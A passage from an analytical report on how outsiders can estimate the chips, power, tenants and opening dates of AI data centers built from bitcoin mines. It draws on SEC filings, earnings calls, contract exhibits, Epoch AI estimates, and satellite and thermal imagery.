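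Chips also differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined performance. It compares the chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can do per second. An H100 can do about 2 million billion, and a B200 in a GB200 server can do about 5 million billion, or 2.5 H100e.

The table also includes a Chinese example, scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate of 112,400 Huawei chips (81,000 H100e) at a 170 MW data center in Horinger.

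| Chips in a 42 MW building | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 1.67 kW | 25,100 | 2.3 | 59,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.09 kW | 20,100 | 2.5 | 51,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.51 kW | 27,800 | 0.7 | 20,000 |

Lake Mariner is unlikely to use Huawei chips, but the example shows how little we can infer about a site's chips from its megawatts. The Huawei building would have the most chips and the least computing power of the three sites. It would count as the largest under an agreement that limited the number of chips, but as the smallest by far under one that limited computing power.

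For a site that hasn't opened, the estimate also depends on which chips will be on sale by then. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) projected that three buildings, CB-3, CB-4 and CB-5, would provide a total of about 974,000 H100e. A month later, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) projected 527,000 for the same buildings. Both projections used a total IT power of 378 MW, so the difference must come from Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips. In October, Epoch AI also cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids by 39%, after assuming that some of the chips would be B300s, an earlier Nvidia model, instead of Rubins.

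Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the chips and when the site opens, allowing about three months between a chip's sale and its use. For a Google data center opening in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. An estimate of the number of chips is therefore much less certain when their owner is unknown.

### Testing the formula at Core Scientific

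Core Scientific has disclosed a chip count that can be used to test the formula. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports more than 185 MW of billable capacity supporting more than 65,000 customer GPUs. That is about 2.8 kW per GPU, a third more than the formula's 2.09 kW.

Part of this difference comes from comparing mismatched totals. The best record of the GPU count is the company's earnings call on March 2, 2026, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Matt Brown, the chief operating officer, gave figures of more than 50,000 GPUs for Denton and about 15,000 for Marble. Those two sites account for all 65,000, so the total apparently leaves out Austin.

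The exact megawatts appeared seven weeks later in an exhibit to a Form 8-K. As of March, Core Scientific was billing for 132 MW at Denton, 37 MW at Marble and 16.5 MW at Austin. Excluding Austin, the 65,000 GPUs had 169 MW, or 2.6 kW each. The formula predicts about 81,000 GPUs for 169 MW, which is still 25% too many.

The most likely explanation is that CoreWeave was still installing GPUs. Brown said the 90 MW northern part of Denton was fully operational, while billing had only just started for a 41 MW hall in the southern part. By the formula, the northern part would hold about 43,000 GPUs. The remaining 7,000 would fill about a third of the new hall. Brown also said CoreWeave was speeding up its installation at Marble that week.

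A comparison from two months earlier gives a similar result. At the end of 2025, Denton had 67 MW billable, enough for about 32,000 GPUs by the formula, but it had just over 16,000, according to CoreWeave's internal messages. Some chips may therefore arrive weeks after billing starts.

But the formula could also overestimate how many GPUs these buildings can hold. Marble has two halls for computing and two for network equipment, so its networking may need more power than Epoch AI's standard allowance. Some of the GPUs could also be B300s, which use more power, although Epoch AI's figures for Meta's data centers imply only about 2.2 kW for each B300. "More than 50,000" is also a minimum, so the actual number could be higher.

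If the halls were only partly empty, the full 590 MW could eventually hold about 280,000 GPUs, compared with about 227,000 if each GPU needs 2.6 kW. Epoch AI seems to have used the 2.6 kW figure for Denton, because its estimate of 253,000 H100e for 262 MW corresponds to roughly 100,000 B200s. Now that all of Denton's contracted buildings are open, a new GPU count from Core Scientific would help show which explanation is right.

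The formula is useful for catching larger mistakes. Nvidia combines two B200s into one "superchip," and Epoch AI warns that industry sources often mix up the names of chips and servers. If Core Scientific were counting superchips, its 65,000 units would contain 130,000 GPUs, with only 1.3 kW for each. That is barely enough for the chips themselves, so the company was almost certainly counting individual GPUs.

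### The company behind the tenant

A site owner has to name the parties to its contract, but it may have no contract with the end user. CoreWeave and Fluidstack can rent a building and then supply the building or its computing to another company. In its April exhibit on the Denton site, Core Scientific described halls designed exclusively for CoreWeave's AI and other high-performance computing, but didn't mention OpenAI, the probable user.

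The announcement can also describe the user without naming it. Cooley, Fluidstack's law firm, wrote that the Abernathy campus would serve a "global hyperscale AI platform" that was developing frontier models. A hyperscaler is normally one of the largest cloud companies, such as Google or Amazon, but the description could also fit a large AI developer. Only a handful of companies fit it, and Anthropic is a reasonable guess because it announced that it would build in Texas with Fluidstack.

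A later filing may never confirm that guess because TeraWulf has reportedly agreed to sell its share of Abernathy to Fluidstack, a private company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hawesville is much clearer because Anthropic signed the lease itself, and TeraWulf had to name it as the tenant.

The owner of the chips can be a different company from the landlord, the tenant and the user. At CB-3, TeraWulf is the landlord and Fluidstack is the tenant, but Epoch AI's August entry lists AI XPV Platform as the owner and Anthropic as the likely user. In July, Epoch AI had listed Fluidstack as the owner of the data center, so a reader could have assumed that the tenant also owned the chips.

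### Reading one contract exhibit

TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), attached to its August 2025 Form 8-K, sets out Google's rights if Fluidstack defaults. It has no blacked-out passages, but a lot is missing.

| Subject | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Owner, acreage and each lease in the chain | The map |
| Building | That Fluidstack leases it from Akela | The Fluidstack lease itself |
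| Power | Google's options depend partly on how much the installed equipment can draw | The number of megawatts used as the baseline |
| Google's fee | How to calculate its share of Akela if it pays | The schedule of fees |
| Equipment | That Google or other companies may own some of it | Chip types, quantities and the other owners' names |
| End user | That a customer might need at least 200 MW | Its name and what it will use the power for |

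TeraWulf called the document a "form of" agreement, probably because it used the same text for more than one lease. The megawatt figure is left blank, with a bullet as a placeholder. The map, lease and fee schedule each have only a title page.

The equipment clauses hint at who might own the chips. Fluidstack had an access agreement with certain "Colocation Parties," dated around the same day, and the contract covers what happens if those parties sell their equipment to Google. Another clause protects the legal owner of equipment that a large customer uses but doesn't own. So in August 2025 the companies were already allowing for a separate chip owner, a year before Epoch AI named one.

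The confidentiality clause helps explain why the published version has so little detail. The companies agreed to keep even the agreement's existence confidential, except where they had to disclose it for legal or business reasons. If the law required disclosure, they were to release only the necessary parts and redact the rest where legally possible. Google could also ask TeraWulf's subsidiary for help seeking confidential treatment.

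Other companies do redact their exhibits. The exhibit list in Core Scientific's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) marks six contracts in which asterisks replace some passages. The company's stated reason follows the SEC's test for redactions. The list also marks nine exhibits with schedules or attachments left out. Three of these are among the six redacted contracts, so a reader who looked only for asterisks would miss the omissions in the other six exhibits.

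Applied Digital (2025) amended a Form 8-K solely to add its lease with CoreWeave for a building it calls Building 4. The company redacted parts of the lease, but readers could still identify the tenant, the date and the subsidiary that owns the building. The subsidiary's name includes "ELN-02," presumably a reference to Ellendale.

A black bar in an online copy may also come from the website rather than the company. Law Insider's *Recognition Agreement* (2025), a copy of Cipher's similar contract with Fluidstack and Google, has a bar over part of the landlord's name. The next lines give the town and the 250-acre property, and Cipher had publicly named the site as Barber Lake, so the website probably added the bar.

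### Filling the gaps from someone else's documents

A landlord's filing can reveal details that its tenant doesn't publish. Fluidstack doesn't report to the SEC, but its landlords do, and one of them, TeraWulf (2025), disclosed that Fluidstack was taking more than 200 MW in New York. Applied Digital, CoreWeave's landlord, published a lease that CoreWeave might have considered too small to report.

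A company can also publish details for lenders that it earlier left out of its disclosures to shareholders. Core Scientific published its April exhibit because it was preparing to sell about $3.3 billion of bonds. The exhibit listed CoreWeave's power allocation at every site, the price per kilowatt and the penalties for late delivery, which start at $20,000 a day after a 30-day grace period. Companies often redact such terms from contracts, and anyone who read only the redacted contracts in March would have missed them.

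Earnings calls sometimes contain evidence about a site's chips. In August 2026, Paul Prager told investors that TeraWulf was working with Fluidstack and Google to align the Lake Mariner buildings with hardware installation. Google would need to help schedule hardware if it were supplying the chips, but has no obvious need to do so as a guarantor. The remark therefore supports Epoch AI's view that the buildings contain Google chips, though it doesn't show how many.

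Even with these documents, outsiders may identify the main user but not everyone who shares the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that an AI supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can often reach it remotely through a cloud service. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in that study, but some of the users could have been in other countries. A cloud company could also reassign a data hall to another customer without changing its lease, so the landlord would have nothing new to report.

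### Training a model or running one

The terms of a typical hosting contract are the same for training an AI model and running a finished one for users. The same chips can do both, and a company can switch between them within hours. Core Scientific says in its annual report that colocation customers control their own hardware, software and data. The rent is the same whether the customer trains a model, runs a chatbot or leaves the hall idle.

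Electricity charges are slightly more informative. In the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific passed on $6.3 million of power charges to its AI hosting customers. If the power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be an average draw of about 57 MW, including cooling, which suggests that a substantial number of machines were running. But the figure is a quarterly total for several sites, so it doesn't show how much power each site used or the hour-by-hour changes that might help distinguish one kind of work from another.

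The building's design doesn't show whether the chips will train models or serve users. Marble's network halls could support training a large model, which requires fast connections between thousands of chips, but a large service for users also needs a lot of networking. Backup power could indicate a service that must stay online, since a training run can restart from a saved copy, but Core Scientific discloses only that it provides generators and batteries according to each customer's requirements. A tenant with a twelve-year lease also has good reason to want a building that suits both uses.

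The user's identity is also weak evidence of whether a site will train models or run finished ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models and serve them to millions of people, so either company could use a site for either purpose. The purpose also affects how to interpret the H100e figure. Epoch AI chose its 8-bit measure with training in mind, and thinks a company running a finished model is more likely to use a simpler format, such as 4-bit whole numbers. Two sites with the same H100e could therefore differ in how many users they can serve.

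## When do filings mislead, and which public records correct them?

Listed miners' filings mislead mostly about the future. When a miner reports that a tenant has signed a lease, the lease nearly always exists. But the opening date the miner gives is often too early, and its figure for power it might use someday deserves little weight. Permits and photographs can show that a building is late, but they rarely show who is using it or what chips it holds.

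The table ranks five kinds of statement from most to least reliable.

| Statement | Why a company might overstate it | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue | To raise its share price and borrow more cheaply | Corrected accounts, lawsuits, SEC penalties, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false figures |
| Signed contract | A first AI tenant can transform a miner's value | Fraud claims, because the contract is a present fact |
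| Current capacity | A large figure suggests a builder that delivers | Fraud claims in principle, but the company can often point to its own definition |
| Delivery date | Tenants and lenders prefer fast builders | Late fees and a lower share price; shareholders seldom win in court if the company warned them |
| Pipeline | Investors may pay for growth that costs little to announce | Very little |

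This order is a judgment based on a few companies. It is roughly the reverse of the order in which the information appears. A miner may advertise a pipeline years before it has a tenant, and it reports audited revenue months after the chips start running.

### Revenue and contracts

None of the miners covered so far is known to have corrected its AI revenue. But auditors can miss errors elsewhere in the accounts, as they did at Core Scientific. In February 2025 the accounting firm Marcum reported on the company's financial controls for 2024 and did not find them ineffective. A year later, after the company found that it had omitted demolition write-downs, Marcum decided to reissue the report to say the controls were ineffective, according to a March 2026 Form 8-K. The company blamed a shortage of trained staff. The omission did not affect estimates of billable capacity based on its hosting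 revenue.

The clearest recent failure of a tenant deal was at Fermi, a US-listed developer that has never mined bitcoin. Fermi planned a campus of up to 11 GW in Amarillo, Texas. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent with an unnamed tenant that had a good credit rating. The letter was non-binding, according to *US Law Firm to Investigate Fermi America over Potential Violations* (Oladimeji, 2025). The tenant also agreed to advance $150 million toward construction, which could have made the site look leased. On December 12 Fermi disclosed that the tenant had ended the agreement, and Fermi's shares fell 33.8%, according to BFA Law, which is seeking investors for a lawsuit over the episode.

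In the *Fermi Complaint* (2026), a shareholder sues on behalf of people who bought the stock, including through the company's share offering. His allegations are unproven, but Fermi has less protection than most miners because the safe harbor for predictions doesn't cover initial public offerings.

A tenant's or lender's own document is often the best check on a contract. For example, Google accepted a large potential bill at Lake Mariner, and Core Scientific's bond documents gave terms that its redacted contracts might have hidden. At Fermi, outsiders couldn't look for a matching document because the tenant was unnamed. That doesn't prove the deal is weak, since Galaxy also began with an unnamed customer, which turned out to be CoreWeave, but it is a good reason to wait for the lease.

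### Accusations against miners

Short sellers profit when a company's shares fall, so they have a strong incentive to look for exaggeration, but also an incentive to exaggerate. In July 2024 one short seller, Culper Research, said that the Childress site of IREN, then called Iris Energy, was unsuitable for AI. IREN's shares fell almost 14%. Analysts at the broker Bernstein replied that the company had never said it would refit the site for AI and was using most of it to expand bitcoin mining, according to CoinDesk (2024).

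An investor sued that October, alleging that deficiencies at Childress had led IREN to overstate its AI prospects. The lead plaintiff dropped the case in March 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, so no court ruled on the claims. Eight months later Microsoft contracted for 200 MW at Childress, and IREN delivered the first 50 MW by August 2026. IREN put up new buildings for Microsoft, so Culper may have been right about the mining halls, but investors who concluded from its report that the land and power connection were unsuitable for AI were wrong. In February 2026 analysts expected AI to supply 71% of IREN's revenue that year, up from 3% in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

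The accusation that TeraWulf overstated how clean its electricity is has better support. The company called itself a "zero-carbon" miner and said its commitment to renewable energy would help it win AI tenants. Hunterbrook Media's *Coal, Crypto, and False Branding* reports that the New York Power Authority, which supplied 45% of the site's energy, said TeraWulf couldn't claim any of that power as renewable. Hunterbrook has a sister fund that trades on its reporting, but here the evidence comes from the power supplier. The accusation gives no reason to doubt that the AI buildings exist.

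The SEC doesn't appear to have brought a public case against any listed miner over its AI claims. The nearest cases involve other kinds of business. In *Geosyn Mining, LLC, Caleb Joseph Ward, and Jeremy George McNutt* (2024), the SEC accused a private Texas mining company and its founders of raising about $5.6 million from more than 60 investors, partly by lying about having favorable power contracts.

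A reliability certificate can mislead if the data center's own management wrote it. Prosecutors charged a data-center chief executive with setting up an entity that claimed to inspect data centers, then drafting letters in its name that gave the executive's own site the top reliability rating. The letters helped win a $10.7 million contract from the SEC. In January 2026 prosecutors agreed to defer the case on conditions that included a payment, according to the SEC's Office of Inspector General (2026). The site had nothing to do with AI or mining, but a tenant or an inspector at a converted mine could be shown a certificate produced the same way.

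### An "operational" building with a cold roof

Even current capacity can be hard to check, because industry listings can treat a site as open when little is happening there. One example is a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by Nebius, which rents out AI chips. In September 2025, Nebius signed a five-year, $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft. It delivered a first batch of GPUs in November and another in February 2026, according to a timeline by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

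Listings described two 50 MW buildings as operational. On March 9, the analytics company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. The first building looked finished, but its rooftop cooling equipment was uniformly cold. Workers were still putting up the second building's steel frame (SynMax, *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026).

SynMax found no heat on June 3 either (*Still Cold*, 2026). On June 25 it saw parts of the first building's cooling system running warm and about 25 of 62 on-site generator units running (*The Weekly Vulcan Report*, 2026). By late August, Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* listed the site as operational at 50 MW, half the capacity in the earlier listings.

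SynMax sells these surveys to investors, so it benefits from finding delays. Residents had also reported a humming noise in March. A few machines running on a cold day might not have warmed the roof much, but that explanation is less convincing for June. Nebius may also have handed over GPUs that Microsoft was not yet using heavily. Tenants pay for the power they reserve, so an operator can bill for a hall that is still cold.

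### Late buildings and imaginary gigawatts

Data centers miss their delivery dates often enough that Denton's delay looks fairly ordinary. A Financial Times analysis of SynMax data suggested that about 40% of US data-center sites due in 2026 would open more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied it.

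Fermi also fell behind schedule. It had aimed to bring about 1.1 GW online by the end of 2026, and it corrected that target in an SEC filing only after its tenant had left, saying it no longer expected to meet it. Cleanview estimated that even if Fermi found a main tenant in April and built as quickly as similar projects, its first buildings would not open until May 2027, about a year late (Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026)).

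Pipelines of announced projects mislead more. Listed companies have announced more than 50 GW of new US data-center capacity by 2030, but SynMax found that much of it was planned and not under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to 11 GW of the capacity announced worldwide for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. Such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity could not have opened that year.

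Cleared land is a much better sign. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, at least 15 months ahead. Many projects due in late 2027 had not cleared theirs at the same stage. But SynMax also expected several projects to beat public expectations over the next few quarters.

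Very few projects seem to be cancelled after land clearing starts. SynMax had identified clearing for projects totaling 136 GW and knew of only one cancellation among them, a solar farm. Many of the others may be recent enough that they could still fail. Even so, cleared land is far stronger evidence than a listing in a project pipeline, and anyone can look for it in free satellite images.

### Steel that wasn't there in Ajman

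The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is the best published comparison of announcements with photographs. One of its two cases is a data center that was under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where Khazna, a large Middle Eastern builder, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Satellite evidence |
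|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Work has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | An image from October 14 shows disturbed ground and a marked-out perimeter |
| April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete; the first phase is due in December 2026 | An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations |
| August 2025 | – | The visible steelwork is nearing completion, with part of the foundation still bare |
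| November 2025 | – | The roof is well advanced |

Khazna had started work, as it said, but apparently announced the steel about four months early. The April photograph was taken 18 days before the announcement, but images from May and June still show workers laying the floor, so fast construction in those 18 days can't explain the discrepancy. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

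The opening date moved by at least 15 months between the two announcements. The original announcement also gave a 15-month deadline for completion. Counted from October 2024, that would be January 2026, later than the promised opening. Khazna may have planned to open some halls before finishing the rest. According to the study, the revised date is much more realistic, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

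These announcements were press releases, so the case doesn't test SEC filings directly. But it shows that free images could have given an outsider reason to doubt the 2025 opening date before Khazna changed it.

### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The study's other case is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI uses to train AI models. In 2024 local authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs dated March 31, 2025, showed 35, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

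The photographs that exposed the extra turbines came from an airplane flight arranged for that purpose. The study's argument that a satellite could also have exposed them is reasonable, since analysts could count the turbines in the later satellite image, but with either method someone first has to decide to look.

In July 2024 the city's electric utility published a map marking an 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. In May 2025 it said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, including 142 MW through the new substation, and had requested another 150 MW. A satellite image showed a third substation about as large as the new one, so an analyst could estimate its capacity and check the estimate against the utility's figure.

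But the utility's number didn't include the turbines, which appeared in permits and photographs. A site with its own generators can use more power than its grid records show, so anyone who relied on those records alone would have underestimated Colossus's power use.

### What can a photograph measure?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the study, they said analysts can't easily tell the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from an image. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that ordinary satellite images can't show anything indoors, but says they can still verify visible equipment and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity.

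The two positions are compatible. Heim and Pilz are right about chips, since three identical 42 MW buildings could differ threefold in computing power depending on whose chips they held. They are partly right about power. Epoch AI has a method for estimating how much power a data center can use, but average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that capacity.

The method relies on the fact that nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and multiplies by the number of units. It then divides by an allowance for heat from lights and power equipment:

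IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions.

Epoch AI has true cooling capacities for only two sites, and its estimates nearly matched both. Compared with less direct evidence, such as known chip counts, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously gives an 80% chance that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates IT power at 100 MW, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the true value is below 71 MW or above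 140 MW.

That estimate would be accurate enough to catch a large shortfall, such as Core Scientific's at the end of 2025, when it had 120 MW billable against a target of 250 MW. It would miss a smaller one, such as a miner delivering 85 MW of a promised 100 MW. Photographs also show cooling equipment in halls that customers haven't accepted yet, so the estimate will usually be closer to energized capacity than to billable capacity.

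Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, so the model doesn't cover them. Combining records helps, as it did for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI had six sources with figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

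### More than half may be missing

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the total, which Epoch AI infers from chip sales, is uncertain. A year earlier, the database's coverage was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database now has 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power (Epoch AI).

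Epoch AI says its database is more likely to miss obscure sites and those below 100 MW. It also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it includes planned sites only if construction has started. When the database had 86 sites, only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of public sources. A bitcoin mine's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that nobody has converted it.

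Satellites also help more with known sites than unknown ones. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI has found new sites by searching whole counties, but it usually relied on a news report to decide where to start. It found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way.

Some of those leads come from the companies themselves. Epoch AI used Core Scientific's investor materials to identify Marble as a CoreWeave site, so its database entry isn't independent evidence of who the tenant is. Epoch AI's later photographs can independently show whether Core Scientific finished the building.

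### Finding a conversion inside existing walls

A refit is the hardest kind of conversion to see, because it needs no cleared land or new roof.

| Record | What it could show in a refit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | New backup generators, often before they arrive | Some authorities don't publish permits online, and backup power may be smaller than the site |
| Building permit | The address, dates and cost of the work | It may describe the work only vaguely |
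| Grid-connection queue | A request for more power | A miner that keeps its old connection may file nothing new |
| Tenant's or lender's filing | The customer, money and deadlines | It may not name the building |
| Mining output | Machines shutting down | Companies usually report a total for all sites |
| Detailed satellite photograph | New cooling units and generators | Someone has to order images of the right mine |
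| Thermal image | Halls going cold, then warming again | Heat doesn't reveal what the computers are doing |

The air-quality permit is probably the best early record of a conversion in the United States. Few bitcoin mines have backup generators, so an application for a row of large diesel engines at a mine would be hard to explain unless the site were becoming an AI data center.

Mining output needs more careful interpretation because it can fall faster than the number of machines a company runs. In the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific mined 57% less bitcoin than a year earlier, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million*. But the number of machines it operated, including customers' machines, had fallen by only about 23% since September 2024. Much of the remaining decline probably came from competition, because Bitcoin's network makes bitcoin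 harder to mine as more machines join. This difficulty reached a record in November 2025, so each machine earned less bitcoin.

Difficulty then fell 19.9% by late July 2026, as ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports. A machine that kept running would have earned about a quarter more bitcoin at the end of that period than at the start, so a miner whose output fell over the same months was almost certainly switching machines off. It might have been making room for AI, or losing money on each bitcoin, as many miners were.

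Repeated thermal images could help separate those explanations. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that showed which sections were running. Mining machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so a single thermal image can't tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats moving fans as strong evidence that an AI data center is operating, but fans can't settle the question here because a working mine has them too.

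A series of images would be more useful. A hall that goes cold for six months, gains new cooling units and then warms up again has probably been converted, while one that stays cold may just be a closed mine. Outsiders have had few chances to try this from orbit. The camera on the satellite that took SatVu's Rockdale image later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu did not launch the replacement until March 30, 2026.

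## Which conversions go unseen because the operator is private or state-owned?

Listed companies do about a third of the world's bitcoin mining. The private companies and governments that do the rest usually have no duty to announce that a mine is becoming an AI data center. Outsiders can still learn about some of these sites from a listed buyer, partner or tenant, or from satellite images, but usually in less detail and often later.

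### How much mining is outside listed companies?

Analysts measure mining by hashrate, the number of guesses that machines make each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* estimates that the listed miners it tracks achieved 319 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, when the whole network averaged 957 EH/s, which gives them a 33% share. A year earlier, 18 listed and soon-to-be-listed miners had 32.5%, up from 21.1% the year before that, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025).

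JPMorgan's estimate is higher, at about 41% of hashrate for US-listed miners in early 2026, according to TheCCPress' *Bitcoin miners hold near-peak hashrate share, hashprice dips*. JPMorgan seems to count the capacity that companies have installed, while TheEnergyMag counts what their machines achieved. On either estimate, most mining takes place outside listed companies.

Nobody seems to publish the listed share of mining by country, but a rough estimate is possible. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts 36.7% of mining in the United States, 17.2% in Russia and 12.2% in China. Listed miners probably do very little in Russia or China, which together have about 29%. That leaves about 37% of world mining with private and state operators outside those two countries. Some of this must be in the United States, where mines had about 345 EH/s. Even if every machine in TheEnergyMag's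 total were there, other operators would have about 26 EH/s, and they probably have much more because several listed miners also operate abroad.

These country figures are uncertain. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, the estimates draw on data from mining pools (groups of miners that share their earnings), machine sales and the use of particular software. They are probably least reliable where miners hide their operations.

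A group's share of mining is also only a rough guide to its share of the convertible power, because machines vary widely in efficiency. If private miners tend to have older machines, their share of the power is larger than their share of mining. The 638 EH/s outside the listed companies would need between 9.6 and 19 GW if a recent machine uses 15 joules per trillion guesses and an old one uses 30. The AI data centers in Epoch AI's database together have 15.1 GW of IT power, so the unlisted mines are a very large pool of powered sites.

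Conversions also distort the comparison, because a site stops counting as mining once its mining machines are removed. Listed miners' hashrate fell 13.4% in the six months to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 10.6% for the network. Excluding Bitdeer, which was expanding quickly, the listed miners' hashrate fell 21.2%. Keel finished shutting all its US mines during that quarter but had no AI revenue yet, so those sites had dropped out of the mining figures without appearing in the AI figures.

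The owner of mining machines may not own the site where they run. Core Scientific has hosted customers' machines for years, and a listed company can likewise keep its machines in a private company's mine. Their hashrate then counts as a listed company's, although the private company would decide whether to convert the building.

Much of the remaining power would be hard to use for AI. Many mines are small, remote or dependent on interruptible power, and US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to some of the countries where miners operate. According to Philpot, Iran's hashrate fell from roughly 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its energy infrastructure. Idle mines there may still have grid connections, but an AI company could hardly rely on them.

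### Fifteen private mines and a listed buyer

On June 15, 2026, SWI Group, an investment company listed in Amsterdam, announced that it had bought a large stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a private bitcoin miner, for $500 million. SWI, which owns the European data-center developer AiOnX, said that Genesis had 15 facilities, mainly in the United States, with 1.3 GW of grid connections, and that it intended to move them from mining to AI (SWI Group, 2026).

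If SWI converted all of that power, it could support about 930 MW of critical IT load at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 MW of total power per megawatt of computing, compared with 590 MW in CoreWeave's entire deal with Core Scientific.

Before the sale, Genesis could largely choose what to tell the public about its mines. Some of its finances became public through a lawsuit in September 2025, when the trust recovering money for creditors of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, sued Genesis over about $1.15 billion that an FTX affiliate had spent on its shares. But the suit concerned past share sales, so it gave outsiders little reason to expect AI chips at the mines.

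The conversion plan became public through SWI, which has shareholders to inform. On the same day, SWI Group (2026) announced a binding agreement to buy enough additional shares to hold a majority. The announcement included a notice that it might contain inside information under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which generally requires listed companies to publish such information as soon as possible. If a private investment fund had bought the same shares, neither side would have had that duty.

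SWI discloses much less in its announcements than companies typically do in a Form 8-K about a hosting contract. It doesn't name the 15 sites, divide the power among them, identify an AI tenant or promise an opening date. It also describes the power inconsistently. The main text refers to 1.3 GW of "energized and approved" connections, some of which may not be live yet, while the description of Genesis at the end refers to more than 1.3 GW of energized land. SWI counts another 2.3 GW from AiOnX toward its total of 3.6 GW of "AI-ready" capacity, although AiOnX's five European sites are still under development.

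*Cracks in the crypto world?* (Amir, 2026) reported the stake SWI bought in Genesis as 77%. The $500 million purchase gave SWI 77.2% of Genesis's $1.124 billion liquidation preference, the money that preferred shareholders would receive before other shareholders if the company were sold or wound up. But it gave SWI only 38.3% of the total shareholding. Anyone using the 77% figure to record who controlled the mines could have wrongly concluded that this purchase alone had given SWI a majority.

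So far, the Genesis plan is more like a listed miner's pipeline than a signed conversion. But it gives outsiders a reason to look for Genesis's mines in Texas, where applications for backup generators could show which site SWI plans to convert first.

### Crusoe sold its mines

Crusoe moved from bitcoin to AI while private, mostly without converting its mines. It began in 2018 by putting containers of mining machines at oil wells, where they ran on natural gas that the producers would otherwise have burned off. In March 2025, it announced that it would sell its mining business to NYDIG, a private bitcoin company, and concentrate on AI.

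Crusoe's best-known AI project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is new construction, so no one would have found it from a list of the company's old mines. Those mines passed from Crusoe to NYDIG, and both companies are private, so if NYDIG converts one of the mines, neither company may have to disclose it.

Crusoe had good reasons to publicize its Abilene, Texas, campus without a securities regulator forcing it to, because it needed billions of dollars from outside investors and had customers to attract. It announced the project in 2024. That October it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, a listed investment manager, to fund the campus, though it described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 company. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners publicly launched Stargate, with Abilene as its first site.

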